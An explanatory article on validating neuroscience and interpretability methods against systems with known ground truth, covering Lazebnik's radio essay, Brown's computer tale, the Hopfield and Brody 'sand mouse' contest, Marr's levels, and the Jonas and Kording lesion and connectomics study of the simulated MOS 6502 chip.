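# Testing analysis methods on systems that are already understood, from microprocessors to small neural networks

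## Why test a method on a system that is already understood

Testing an analysis method on a known system means applying it to something people already understand, such as a computer chip or a small artificial neural network, and comparing the result with how the system actually works. Neuroscientists, who study how brains produce behaviour, have reason to do this. So do researchers in the younger field of mechanistic interpretability, who study how artificial neural networks (the technology behind chatbots and image recognition) produce their outputs. Both groups record activity inside a system, disturb its parts and draw conclusions about how it works. They usually have no known answer to check those conclusions against, for example when an analysis suggests that a certain brain region stores the location of a sound.

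In *Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) credits a high school mathematics teacher with the advice to try an approach on a problem with a known solution. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied this idea to neuroscience. They used standard methods for analyzing brain data on a simulated chip, and the methods revealed much less about the chip than an engineering student learns. Ground truth is the correct answer about a system, known independently of the method being tested. A known system is one for which the relevant ground truth is available.

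Without ground truth, researchers rely on weaker signs of success. Lindsay (2022) points out in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that a method can be mathematically sound and produce striking results without helping anyone understand the system. Complex systems are hard to understand but, in Lindsay's phrase, "easy to find stories in". Researchers can't rely on the feeling that they understand a system either, since misunderstanding often feels the same. And analyses that led nowhere tend to go unpublished, so the literature may make the tools look better than they are. Interpretability has a similar gap. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a 2025 review, notes that the field has no accepted metrics for whether an explanation is complete or faithful to the network.

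### Units, weights and layers

An artificial neural network consists of units, which are simple calculators loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit receives numbers from other units and multiplies each number by a weight, the strength of that particular connection. It adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed rule. The result is the unit's activity. For inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ,

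activity = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

where f can be as plain as "keep the total if it is positive, otherwise give zero". With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −0.2, the total is 1 − 0.6, and the unit's activity is 0.4. Designers usually arrange the units in layers. The first layer takes in the data, for instance the brightness of every dot in a photograph; each later layer works on the activity of the layer before; the last one gives the output, such as the label "cat". In a recurrent network the units also feed back on each other, so that activity evolves over time.

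Designers choose a neural network's layout, but a learning algorithm sets the individual weights, usually starting from random values and adjusting them over many examples until the network performs its task. Afterwards a researcher can read every weight, record every unit at once and change any part, which is far more access than anyone has to a brain. *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration* (2026), a review of models of how the senses combine, describes such networks as fully observable and fully malleable.

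### The main families of method

Suppose researchers who have never seen the inside of a supermarket cash register try to explain it with the tools of neuroscience.

The team might start by mapping every component and connection in the register. Neuroscientists call a complete map of this kind for a nervous system a connectome. The register's map would show which parts can influence which others, but not what any of them is doing when the cashier rings up a loaf of bread.

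A lesion, which interpretability researchers call an ablation, removes or disables a part to see what the system can no longer do. If the register stops totalling bills once a component is gone, the component matters, but it might do the adding or only supply power to the parts that add. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. Disabling a part can also affect other parts. In their example from zebra finches, suddenly silencing a song region disrupts singing at once, while permanently damaging it causes only a temporary deficit, because the sudden silencing also disrupts downstream circuits.

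A tuning curve plots a unit's average activity against a property of the stimulus or the output. The team could plot how often each component switches on against the price on the display, and might find one that switches on most often at around five dollars. That component could be calculating the price, but it could equally be upstream or downstream of the calculation. Jonas and Kording raise the same problem for neurons.

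Functional connectivity means links that researchers infer from statistical relations in activity, rather than physical wires. Granger causality is a common technique for inferring them. To test for a link from part X to part Y, the analyst predicts Y's future activity twice, once from Y's past alone and once from the past of both parts. If adding X improves the prediction, the analyst draws an arrow from X to Y. In the register, an arrow from the keypad to the adding circuit might reflect a real path. But an arrow can also appear between two parts with no path between them if a clock elsewhere in the machine drives both with different delays.

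With thousands of signals to examine, the team may use dimensionality reduction, which summarises the activity of many parts by a few shared patterns. Principal component analysis, the best-known version, picks the patterns that account for the most variation. *Representation biases* (2025) questions whether the share of variation a signal explains is a good proxy for its importance, as much of this work assumes. A flickering display could dominate the register's patterns, while the digit carried from one column to the next hardly shows up in them, even though the sum depends on it.

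Decoding, or probing in interpretability, tests whether a fact can be read from the recorded activity, usually with a simple statistical model trained for the purpose. The team might decode whether the customer bought milk. The register needs only the price to compute the total, so the signals may contain this information even if it plays no part in the total. Hu and colleagues describe a similar case in humans, where researchers can decode the category of a seen object from activity across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object.

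A repair technician could mark every one of the team's conclusions about the register. For a brain there is no technician.

### Four things that can be known

People can know quite different things about a system, and the quality of a test depends on how closely their knowledge matches what the method is supposed to reveal.

Knowing a system's wiring is enough to evaluate a method for inferring connections, but not to establish how the system computes. *FlyHack* (2026) examined flyvis, a model of the fly's visual system constrained by mapped connections. Which circuits passed the study's criterion depended on how the study represented a circuit and varied between trained versions of the model. The known wiring made rival explanations concrete enough to test against each other, but it was not enough to identify a single explanation.

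Engineers understand the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console, at every level. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, and the decoded signals switch on parts such as the arithmetic unit. That unit contains one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates with known truth tables, and the gates are made of transistors whose exact positions on the silicon are recorded. A researcher can therefore check a claim about any of these levels against the known mechanism. Simulations allow similar checks when their builders know the governing equations. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) uses a simulated zebrafish in this way, and scores candidate models on how well they predict neural activity and how well they recover the mechanisms that produced it.

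Experimenters may know only the function a system computes, meaning which output goes with which input. *Pando* (2026) tests interpretability methods on models with a known decision tree (a chain of questions leading to a verdict), which provides exact ground truth about behaviour. But different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether the number of ones in a sequence so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, yet they differed in how many units carried the answer. The same paper describes a more extreme pair, a recurrent network and a chain without feedback whose outputs match exactly at a set delay. An experimenter who only sets the input and reads the output at that delay can never tell them apart. Recording a single interior unit distinguishes them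 with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

Finally, they may know that an effect is absent. A null system is one that lacks the effect or mechanism a method is meant to detect. For example, if a cash register has no clock or calendar and receives no information about the date, an analysis that finds a circuit for detecting Tuesdays in it has produced a false positive. This is often the easiest ground truth to obtain, because researchers can establish that the register has no access to the date without understanding how the rest of it works.

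A trained network does not fit neatly into this scheme. Its owner knows every weight and can calculate every activity, but may still not know what procedure the network follows. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, use such networks to illustrate neuroscience after complete experimental success. Researchers have the full connectivity, the activity of every unit, the learning rule and the whole training history, but still lack a meaningful understanding. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, make the same point about image recognition. Fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects. Training then produces millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording could not say how the network distinguishes a cat from a dog beyond pointing to those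 weights and the elementary operations.

Lindsay argues that trained networks are useful for testing methods because tests with known answers have weaknesses. Researchers who know the answer may unknowingly steer towards it and then credit the method, and hand-made test data tend to contain only the simple mechanisms their makers expected. Lindsay instead proposes using the method's result to make a prediction, then testing it by intervening on the network. For example, an analysis of a network that classifies handwritten digits in noisy images might separate the activity patterns that reflect the noise from those that reflect the digit. If the analysis is right, removing the noise patterns should improve classification. A failed prediction counts against the analysis, while a successful one is good evidence but weaker than a match with a fully known answer, because more than one mechanism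 may be consistent with the same result.

### Marr's levels

Cognitive science has a standard description of the gap between knowing the weights and knowing the procedure. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) argued that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels, which he explained using a cash register.

The top level is the problem, meaning what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. A cash register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. Marr notes that these conditions together define addition. The middle level is the algorithm and the way the device represents its inputs and outputs. A register might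 use ordinary decimal digits, add the rightmost column first and carry when the sum exceeds nine. The bottom level is the physical implementation. A child may carry out with a pencil the same algorithm that the register carries out with transistors.

Marr described the levels as only loosely coupled, because a problem can usually be solved by several algorithms and an algorithm can run on very different hardware. An earlier version of the scheme, in Marr and Poggio's *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (1976), had four levels, including a separate one for committing an algorithm to particular mechanisms. Poggio later recalled that the scheme grew out of work on fly vision that had distinguished circuits, algorithms and behaviour, and that Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation.

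In Marr's terms, the owner of a trained network knows the bottom level, the implementation, in full and has at least a rough statement of the problem, since somebody chose the task. The owner doesn't know the algorithm, the middle level, which Lindsay suggests is roughly what most systems neuroscientists are looking for. Marr urged extreme caution in drawing conclusions about algorithms from recordings of neurons, and compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone.

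### Standards of understanding

Even with complete ground truth, someone has to decide how much a method must deliver before it passes. Researchers have used three main standards.

The most common test of understanding is prediction. Neuroscientists often count it in a model's favour that it reproduces recorded activity, though Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, question how much that reveals about the brain's computation. The zebrafish study sets a harder test by also measuring error under a kind of stimulus absent from training. It treats low error there as a strong sign of the right mechanism, an assumption that can be checked because the true equations are available. Gao and Ganguli would be reluctant to say that anyone understood a system whose behaviour could be predicted only by running a detailed simulation. They prefer the physicist Richard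 Feynman's benchmark, that a person understands a theory if they can say something about the solutions of its equations without solving them. Some interpretability researchers apply a version of the prediction test to people. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends showing people an explanation of part of a model, asking them to predict what the model will do on new inputs, and comparing their accuracy with that of people who had no explanation.

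A more practical standard is repair or replacement. Lazebnik judges accumulated knowledge by whether it helps to fix a broken device. Jonas and Kording add that researchers understand a part once they can describe its inputs, outputs and transformation accurately enough for a synthetic component to replace it. Someone could pass either test without understanding how the original part works. A technician can swap a scorched component without knowing what it does, and a replacement may copy a part's behaviour while working differently inside. Gurushankar and Grover (2021) try to rule this out in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*. Their definition requires an investigator to name a minimal set of changes that would give the circuit some desired new behaviour, where each change alters what one node computes at one moment. The investigator must also work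 from a short description, which rules out storing a simulation of the entire circuit and searching by trial and error. They prove that no general procedure can meet this definition for every system, although they work through simple cases where it can be met.

The third standard is a hierarchical account, which explains a system in terms of parts, and those parts in terms of smaller parts, down to the physical elements. Engineers have one for the 6502, and Jonas and Kording judged their analyses against it. Gao and Ganguli want something similar for the brain, a series of models from coarse to fine, each able to predict behaviour at its own resolution. This would let researchers learn which biological details matter.

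Researchers disagree about whether such an account exists for every system. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that one exists for networks that perform complicated tasks. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, but nobody knew of a comparably short recipe for Go, and a network that recognises thousands of kinds of object has learned a great deal of detail about the world that may be impossible to summarise briefly. They suggest that neuroscientists study how brains learn and develop instead. Lindsay accepts that some networks may have no satisfying description, but thinks it reasonable to expect one shorter than a full list of weights and activities, for both brains and artificial networks. If extensive testing showed that simplified accounts were mostly unattainable, Lindsay thinks neuroscientists should take that finding seriously.

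## Thought experiments on radios and computers

Scientists used thought experiments to argue about these methods long before anyone tried them on a real chip. Richard Gregory, a British psychologist who studied vision, gave an early example around 1960. If someone takes a resistor out of a radio, the radio may start to howl, but it doesn't follow that the resistor's function was to suppress howling. Gregory thought that when damage to a brain region produced a new symptom, neurologists often made the same mistake and concluded that the region had been suppressing the symptom.

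A radio howls because of feedback, in which some of an amplifier's output leaks back to its input and is amplified again. If each trip round this loop multiplies the signal by 0.9, about half a per cent of it is left after 50 trips, which is too little to hear. With a multiplier of 1.1, the signal grows more than a hundredfold in 50 trips. Many parts affect the multiplier, including resistors meant to set a voltage elsewhere in the circuit, and removing any of them could push it above 1.

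Gregory returned to the radio example much later, in an interview for Web of Stories, an archive of filmed recollections, and said that taking out a part leaves "a modified total system", in which the remaining parts all work differently because their surroundings have changed. Gregory accepted that functions have rough locations in the brain, with vision in one place and memory in another, but doubted that researchers could work out what each piece does by removing it. Gregory saw the same problem in brain imaging, where researchers observe a region becoming more active and have to relate that to what the whole brain is doing.

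### Lazebnik's broken radio

Lazebnik studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves, in a field that was producing about 10,000 papers a year. An older colleague, David Papermaster, had warned that booming fields reach a stage where their neat models fail and new facts only add to the confusion. Lazebnik saw the same pattern in research on single proteins. More than 23,000 publications had dealt with p53, which suppresses tumours, yet what it does seemed more mysterious than ever. Lazebnik suspected a flaw in how biologists approach problems, and looked for a well-understood system on which to test their approach.

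For his essay, Lazebnik chose a broken transistor radio that his wife had brought from Russia. It had about a hundred components, roughly the number of molecules in a fairly complex signalling pathway (a chain of molecules that passes a message through a cell). The biologists in the essay know only that the box is supposed to play music.

The biologists first get funding for a large supply of identical working radios. They open the radios and sort the parts into families by appearance, such as square metal objects and round, brightly coloured objects with two legs. Someone changes the colours of the parts, and a trained listener hears a slight distortion. This leads to many papers and a lively debate.

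Removing components one at a time works better, as does shooting the radios at close range with metal particles and examining the ones that malfunction. Lazebnik uses the shooting to represent causing random mutations and looking for their effects. A lucky researcher finds a wire whose loss stops the music. The wire is the only link between the radio and a long extendable object, which researchers name the Most Important Component. Then a graduate student discovers a graphite object that also seems essential, and shows that the radio can play without the extendable one. The two camps argue until somebody finds a switch that determines which of the two objects the radio needs.

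An engineer would probably recognise a telescopic aerial for one waveband, a rod aerial for another and the switch between them. Both camps have correct data, but they make no progress in their dispute over which object is more important because neither knows what its object does.

Eventually the biologists have catalogued every part, mapped every connection and recorded the effect of removing each part. Lazebnik says this knowledge would sometimes help them repair a broken radio. If a component is red in working radios but black and smelling of burnt paint in the broken one, replacing it will probably fix the radio. Lazebnik thinks such successes explain why drug companies are so keen to find a single faulty "target" for each disease.

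But the radio also has tunable components, and it may be silent because several of them are wrongly set. A simple tuned circuit shows why this is so hard to find. A coil and a capacitor together respond most strongly to one frequency,

f = 1 / (2π√(LC))

where L is the inductance of the coil and C the capacitance of the capacitor. With 200 microhenries and 100 picofarads, the frequency is about 1,125 kilohertz, in the middle of the AM band. If the capacitance drifts up by 10%, the frequency falls to about 1,073 kilohertz and the station is lost. The capacitor looks the same as before and is still connected to the same parts, so neither the catalogue nor the wiring map contains any sign of the fault. If several circuits have drifted, correcting one of them may not bring back the music either, and a search that changes one part at a time can pass over the right answer without noticing it.

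### The missing language

An engineer or a trained repairer could fix the radio, and Lazebnik attributes the difference to language. Biologists draw diagrams with a favourite protein in the middle and arrows to everything else. They write that a balance between two groups of proteins "appears to control the cell viability", which doesn't make a specific prediction. A circuit diagram follows fixed rules, so every engineer reads it the same way and can pick out familiar groups of parts, such as an amplifier, in a device they have never seen. It also gives the values that matter, like the capacitance in the formula above, and leaves out colour and shape. Engineers can therefore calculate what the circuit should do and compare that with what it does. Lazebnik notes that biochemists used to work this way. They measured rates and concentrations, and when these differed from the calculated values,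 they looked for a missing enzyme.

Lazebnik expected some biologists to object that cells are too complex for engineering methods. Lazebnik replies that an approach that is inefficient on a simple system is unlikely to do better on a more complex one, and that things look complex partly because people don't understand them. Others might object that living things are fundamentally different from machines. Lazebnik compares this to the old belief that only a vital force could make organic chemicals, which chemists abandoned after one of them made urea from inorganic materials. Still others would say that biologists know too little to analyse cells as engineers analyse circuits, but Lazebnik thinks a formal description would help show them what to measure.

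Lazebnik concedes in the essay that the story may exaggerate how helpless purely experimental work is, a point that later summaries tend to omit. The story uses repairing the radio as the test of understanding, but nobody repaired it. According to a caption, the radio is still broken partly because its circuit diagram went missing.

### Brown's computer

*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) moves the story to neuroscience. A group of specialists, each with a recognisable method, finds a computer and wants to know how it works.

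A specialist in EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, fits a cap of electrodes to the computer's main circuit board. Voltages near the disk controller rise whenever the computer reads the disk. Imaging researchers then build a heat-measuring camera and find that arithmetic warms parts of the processor, while file operations warm the disk. When they study networks, they call the processor a hub because its activity correlates with that of different parts in different tasks. They also find a network in the idle machine, because the computer occasionally moves data between memory and disk and checks its own temperature.

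A neurophysiologist lowers a fine electrode into the processor and finds a spot that becomes active for some numbers and not for others. The spot carries a single binary digit of the numbers in the calculation. For ordinary whole numbers in binary, the digit that stands for fours is on for 4, 5, 6 and 7, off from 8 to 11, and on again from 12 to 15. A tuning curve of this activity misleadingly resembles that of a cell with a broad and rather odd preference for certain numbers. After finding similar spots nearby, the neurophysiologist announces the discovery of a "number representation area".

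Finally, a neuropsychologist points out that none of this proves that any part is necessary, an objection Brown considers reasonable. She collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows in various places, tests them extensively and picks out the few whose only problem is with the video output. The damage in these machines overlaps at the video card, so she concludes that the card is necessary for video.

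Her conclusion and most of the others in the tale are correct, and some are useful. By comparing 25 normal computers with 25 that have broken disk controllers, the imaging researchers learn to diagnose the fault in other machines. They could then replace the broken controller and pass Lazebnik's repair test without knowing how a computer works. Brown sets a stricter standard than repair, paraphrasing Feynman to say that people who can't recreate a thing may not have understood it.

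Like Lazebnik, Brown blames the lack of a common framework. Engineers have circuit theory, while neuroscientists have separate models that each cover a few phenomena, and many experimenters don't know what the models imply. Brown wants every neuroscientist to be able to read a mathematical model, and wants experiments to test specific mechanisms. The tale cites Carandini's *From Circuits to Behavior: A Bridge Too Far?* (2012), which argues that the gap between circuits and behaviour is too wide to cross directly, and that neuroscientists should first identify the computations that groups of neurons perform.

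Krauss and Schilling (2020), in *Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions*, apply both stories to research on tinnitus, the perception of sound with no outside source. They argue that a good hypothesis would have helped, because researchers who suspected that a chip does arithmetic could have looked for circuits that add single binary digits. They also think that testing one verbal hypothesis after another will never be enough, and that researchers must build models that perform the task. Their paper credits Lazebnik with requiring that a synthetic component be able to replace the original, but Jonas and Kording set that standard, and Lazebnik asked only for a repair.

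### A simulated mouse with a hidden principle

In Lazebnik's and Brown's stories, the author decides what the investigators find. In 2000, the physicist and neuroscientist John Hopfield and the neuroscientist Carlos Brody challenged real investigators to work out how a simulated brain recognised the spoken word "one". They had built the simulation themselves and called it *Mus silicium*, or "sand mouse". It had 800 neurons according to Princeton University's *Neuroscience contest prompts "thinking about thinking"* (2000), but 660 according to IEEE's *figure out the smart mouse*, a press release from the engineers' professional body. After hearing the word only once, the simulation could recognise it in noise, or when someone said it quickly or slowly.

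Contestants could study data on the mouse's anatomy and electrical activity, and submit their own sound files to see how it responded. They had until 1 December either to explain how the mouse recognised "one" or to use the same principle and number of neurons to give it a new behaviour (HPCwire, 2000).

The hidden principle concerned timing. Wills (2004) is a Cambridge thesis on a winning entry that recognised ten words with about 1,000 simulated neurons. It describes two key mechanisms, in which firing rates become equal for a moment and the neurons then fire in step. Suppose three neurons each detect a different sound, and each starts firing at 100 spikes a second when it detects that sound, then slows steadily.

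| Neuron | Sound occurs at | Rate falls by, per millisecond | Rate at 400 ms | Rate at 600 ms if the word is 1.5 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 ms | 0.15 | 40 | 10 |
| B | 100 ms | 0.20 | 40 | 10 |
| C | 200 ms | 0.30 | 40 | 10 |

The three rates meet at 400 milliseconds. Neurons firing at the same rate can easily synchronise, and another neuron can detect the synchrony. If the speaker takes one and a half times as long, the sounds arrive at 0, 150 and 300 milliseconds and the rates still meet, but at a lower value. If the sounds come in a different order, the rates don't meet in this way. The mouse can therefore recognise a word at different speeds without measuring the speed. A researcher who averaged each neuron's activity over the whole word would miss the brief synchrony that makes this possible.

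A group led by David MacKay at Cambridge won first place, and Benjamin Rahn, a graduate student at the California Institute of Technology, came second. Brody said both showed how deduction could lead to the answer "and only to this answer". So people can sometimes work out the principle of a neural circuit from anatomy, recordings and experiments. Hopfield set the challenge partly to encourage this kind of reasoning, because he believed biologists are too quick to collect new data when they may already have the facts they need.

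The contest was easier than real neuroscience in one important way, because the contestants knew that the circuit had a single principle behind it and that its makers considered it discoverable. Neuroscientists have no such assurance about the brain. Princeton University reported 17,000 extra visitors to the site in one week but didn't report how many people tried and failed, so the contest can't show how often such reasoning works. In *On the Precarious Path of Reverse Neuro-Engineering* (2009), Marom and colleagues tried to infer the design principle of a simple system whose mechanism they knew, and found that sound reasoning from full data could lead to the wrong principle.

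### Replies and sequels

Gregory's argument holds even though an author can make an imaginary investigator fail. He claims that a part's function can't be validly inferred just from what happens when the part is removed. One counterexample is enough to show this, such as a radio that howls after losing a part whose function wasn't to suppress howling.

Lazebnik and Brown make a broader claim, that the usual methods don't lead to understanding, but what happens in their stories depends heavily on each author's choices. Lazebnik's biologists never measure a voltage, because Lazebnik assumes that most biologists pay little attention to physics. Brown's specialists hardly ever combine their results. Nothing in Brown's story rules out the neurophysiologist recording from many neighbouring spots at once, noticing that the pattern for 8 regularly followed the patterns for 3 and 5, and guessing that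 the circuit adds. The stories describe plausible ways for the methods to fail, but testing whether they do fail required a real system, so Jonas and Kording tried the methods on a simulated chip.

Another objection is that people design radios, while brains and cells evolved. Schultz (2023), in *mSphere of Influence*, a former electrical engineer who now studies microbes, agrees that the inside of a radio looks as impenetrable as the inside of a cell. But a radio comes with an instruction manual. Schultz pairs Lazebnik's essay with a paper by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell about a radio that nobody designed. Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and varies the most successful of many random designs, to produce a circuit that oscillates. One resulting circuit oscillated by picking up radio signals from nearby computers, using the tracks on its circuit board as an aerial.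 This is a problem both for the comparison with radios and for Lazebnik's remedy, a formal language, because such a language records the properties its users already believe to be important, and evolution can use others. A standard circuit diagram, for example, shows a track as a plain connection, so an engineer reading it would have no reason to suspect an aerial.

Kamoun (2017), in *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?*, questions whether biologists need deep understanding. Kamoun sees a clear-cut separation between an organism's software, the information in its genome, and its hardware, the organism itself. On this view, scientists with gene-editing tools can "hack" living things much as programmers alter code. If Kamoun is right, a successful repair is weak evidence of understanding. Whether a repair can succeed without understanding may also depend on the fault. Editing one faulty gene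 resembles replacing the burnt component, which Lazebnik's biologists could manage. It is less clear that editing would help when many parts are slightly out of tune, because the editor would still need to know which settings to change and by how much.

Some retellings have narrowed Lazebnik's argument. One example is *Can a Plant Biologist Fix a Thermostat?*, a 2025 sequel to work by Lazebnik, Jonas and Kording, and Kamoun. In its version of the radio story, a biologist removes a transistor, the radio stops, and the biologist declares the transistor the most crucial component. This is close to Gregory's point, but Lazebnik described removing components as one of the more successful approaches and put most of the blame on the lack of a quantitative language.

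That complaint is now out of date. Lazebnik described systems biology, which models cells as whole systems, as a rapidly developing field, but he found the languages available at the time either not quantitative or too new to judge. Biologists now have a widely used standard, the Systems Biology Markup Language (SBML), for describing a model's components, reactions and rates so that different computer programs can run it. The concern has shifted to the quality of the models, and *Making Models That Matter* (Hancock, Anton and colleagues, 2026) addresses how to make them trustworthy and useful.

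SBML has also made it possible to run a scored test similar to Lazebnik's. In *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab* (2025), an AI language model takes the biologist's role. It receives a model of a simulated biological system with some mechanisms missing, requests experiments, analyses the results with its own code and submits a complete SBML model. The score depends on how closely the submission matches the true system under various disturbances, so an SBML model that only fits the data already collected can still score badly.

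## The MOS 6502 microprocessor study: what was done and found

Jonas and Kording posted the first version of their study in May 2016 and published it in January 2017. Jonas's project page, *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, describes the problem that motivated the study. Neuroscientists need the right data to tell whether a new analysis method is useful, but they can't tell whether the data will be useful until they can test the method. A simulated chip avoids this problem because it can produce as much data as researchers need, and they already know how it works. Jonas and Kording ran seven kinds of analysis on the chip, from tracing its wiring to summarising the activity of all its transistors at once.

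### How the chip works

MOS Technology's *MCS6500 Microcomputer Family Hardware Manual* (1976) describes how the 6502 fetches and carries out instructions one after another. Sixteen wires, called the address bus, carry the number of the memory location to be read or written, which allows for 65,536 locations. Eight other wires, called the data bus, carry data to or from that location. A read/write line sets the direction, with a high voltage for reading and a low voltage for writing.

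The chip contains small stores called registers, most of which hold eight binary digits. The accumulator holds the results of most arithmetic. Registers X, Y and S hold numbers that the chip uses to work out addresses, and a status register records details such as the outcome of the last calculation. The program counter, which is twice as long as the others, holds the address of the next instruction.

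Suppose the instruction is to add a number from memory to the accumulator. The chip puts the program counter's contents on the address bus, reads the instruction from the data bus, and stores it in an instruction register. A decoder then switches control wires on and off according to the instruction and the number of clock cycles since it began. When the number arrives from memory, these wires send it to one input of the arithmetic unit and the accumulator's contents to the other. The arithmetic unit holds its answer for only one cycle, so on the next cycle the control wires route the sum back to the accumulator.

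The addition uses a row of one-bit adders, each of which takes two binary digits and a carry. When 5 and 3 (0101 and 0011 in binary) are added, the rightmost adder gets 1 and 1, so it outputs 0 and carries 1. The second and third adders each get a 0, a 1 and the carry, so they also output 0 and carry 1. The fourth gets two 0s and the carry and outputs 1, so the result is 1000, or 8.

A clock keeps all this in step with two alternating pulses. The address and read/write lines settle during the first pulse, and data moves during the second. At one million cycles a second, memory has about 575 billionths of a second to respond to each request.

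The adders and registers are made of transistors, which are switches with three terminals. A voltage on one terminal, the gate, connects the other two. The simplest useful circuit is an inverter, which outputs the opposite of its input. It consists of one transistor and a pull-up, a component that acts as a resistor and keeps the output at 1 while the transistor is off. An input of 1 turns the transistor on, which connects the output to ground and drops it to 0.

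### From photographs to a simulator

The 6502's designers laid it out by hand on drafting boards, and no digital version was available. Greg James, Barry Silverman and Brian Silverman recovered the circuit from real chips in a project called Visual6502. According to NESdev Wiki's *Visual6502wiki/Photos of MOS 6502D*, in summer 2009, after hot sulphuric acid had removed the casing, they photographed the chip's surface, stripped off the upper layers, photographed the silicon underneath and aligned the two images.

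The team then represented every feature in every layer as a polygon. They could derive the circuit from these shapes using simple rules about how the layers overlap, since a transistor lies wherever a gate wire crosses a conducting strip of silicon. *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action* (James, Silverman and Silverman, 2010) reports only 8 errors among more than 20,000 components, all of which the team corrected as they worked.

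Accounts of the tracing differ. Jonas and Kording describe 72 photographs and a combination of computer vision and human labelling, much like current work on mapping brains. Visual6502's *F.A.Q* says there were around 200 photographs and that the team drew the polygons by hand. They had spent about two months on automatic tracing, but because of dirt, damage and ambiguous features, cleaning up the results took longer than redrawing everything. The hand drawing took one person about a month of spare time.

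The circuit has 3,510 transistors that switch. The team also inferred 1,018 pull-ups from the layout, because the photographs didn't capture the layer that would have identified them. *Intel x86 documentation has more pages* (2013), a blog post, gives a total of 4,528. The experiments involve only the 3,510 switching transistors.

In the simulation, each transistor is either fully on or fully off and switches instantly. The real chip has resistance, capacitance and delays, which the simulation replaces with a few rules of thumb. For example, if power and ground briefly connect, the simulation treats the connected wires as grounded. It is still accurate enough to run commercial video games.

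### Three games as behaviours

Jonas and Kording treated the games console as an animal, the processor as its brain and each game as a behaviour. They tried four games and kept Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which reliably drove the console's graphics chip and produced pictures. They simulated ten seconds of each, or more than 250 frames. Their simulator ran at 1,000 clock cycles a second, so it would need nearly three hours to simulate ten seconds of a real chip running at one million cycles a second.

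The recordings show the machine starting up and running the games without a player, because the simulator was too slow for anyone to play and the circuits that read the joystick had not yet been reconstructed. The simulation still produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, covering the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

### Sorting transistors by their wiring

With a complete wiring diagram in hand, a neuroscientist would probably start by looking for types of cell. The method for doing this on the chip came from an earlier paper. Jonas and Kording (2015), in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics*, assume that every part belongs to one hidden type, and that the chance of a connection between two parts depends only on their types and the distance d between them. In one version,

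p = p_min + (p_max − p_min) / (1 + exp((d − μ)/λ))

where μ is the distance at which the chance of a connection has fallen halfway from its maximum to its minimum, and λ sets how gradually it falls. Each pair of types has its own μ and λ. With μ at 50 micrometres, λ at 10, and the chance ranging from 0.01 to 0.9, two parts 30 micrometres apart connect with a probability of 0.79. At 80 micrometres it is 0.05.

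The algorithm sorts parts into types without being given the number of types. It adds new types where they help and revises the assignments many times to find those that best explain the wiring. On artificial wiring that followed its assumptions, it found the right types. It did worse under model mismatch, which means that the data came from a different process than the one the method assumes. It greatly overestimated the number of types when parts could belong to several at once, and it performed poorly overall when the differences between types were gradual. On 950 cells from a mouse retina, its results matched the main classes that anatomists recognise but not their full list of 71 types.

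The researchers chose the region of the chip containing registers X, Y and S. The photographs didn't show which of a transistor's two switched terminals was the input and which was the output, so the method grouped transistors using six tables of connections, one for each ordered pair of terminals. The researchers then compared the groups with the original schematics. One group contained the clocked transistors, which store the chip's digital state. The transistors in two other groups had a terminal connected to ground and served mostly as inverters. Those in another group controlled whether the three registers read data from an internal bus or wrote data to it.

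These groups are correct, and the 2015 paper presents them as types that a computer architect would recognise. Two years later, Jonas and Kording described the same result as "superficially impressive" and nowhere near an understanding of how the processor works. The two assessments are compatible because the first is about whether the method can find groups of transistors with similar jobs, and the second is about whether those groups explain how the chip computes. Someone who knows that a set of transistors controls access to a register still doesn't know when or why the chip allows that access. Jonas and Kording also point out that the chip has only one physical type of transistor, so the "types" reflect where transistors sit in the circuit.

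The simulation required knowledge of the chip's wiring, but simulating the chip was not enough to explain how it worked.

### Disabling one transistor at a time

In the lesion experiment, Jonas and Kording forced the gate of each of the 3,510 transistors high, one at a time, so that the transistor stayed on, and then started each game. They counted a game as lost if the console failed to draw the first frame. In the inverter described above, this kind of lesion fixes the output at 0 whatever the input.

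| Result of forcing one transistor on | Number of transistors | Share of 3,510 |
|---|---|---|
| All three games fail | 1,560 | 44.4% |
| Two games fail | 200 | 5.7% |
| One game fails | 186 | 5.3% |
| No game fails | 1,565 | 44.6% |

The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which doesn't affect the argument.

A neuroscientist who found 186 parts that each stopped a single behaviour might well conclude that they were Donkey Kong transistors or Space Invaders transistors. In their 2016 preprint, Jonas and Kording imagined someone concluding that such transistors were "uniquely responsible" for a game. In the published version they changed this to "uniquely necessary", the most the experiment could support. In both versions they call the finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors implement simple functions, such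 as adding binary digits, that are not specific to any game.

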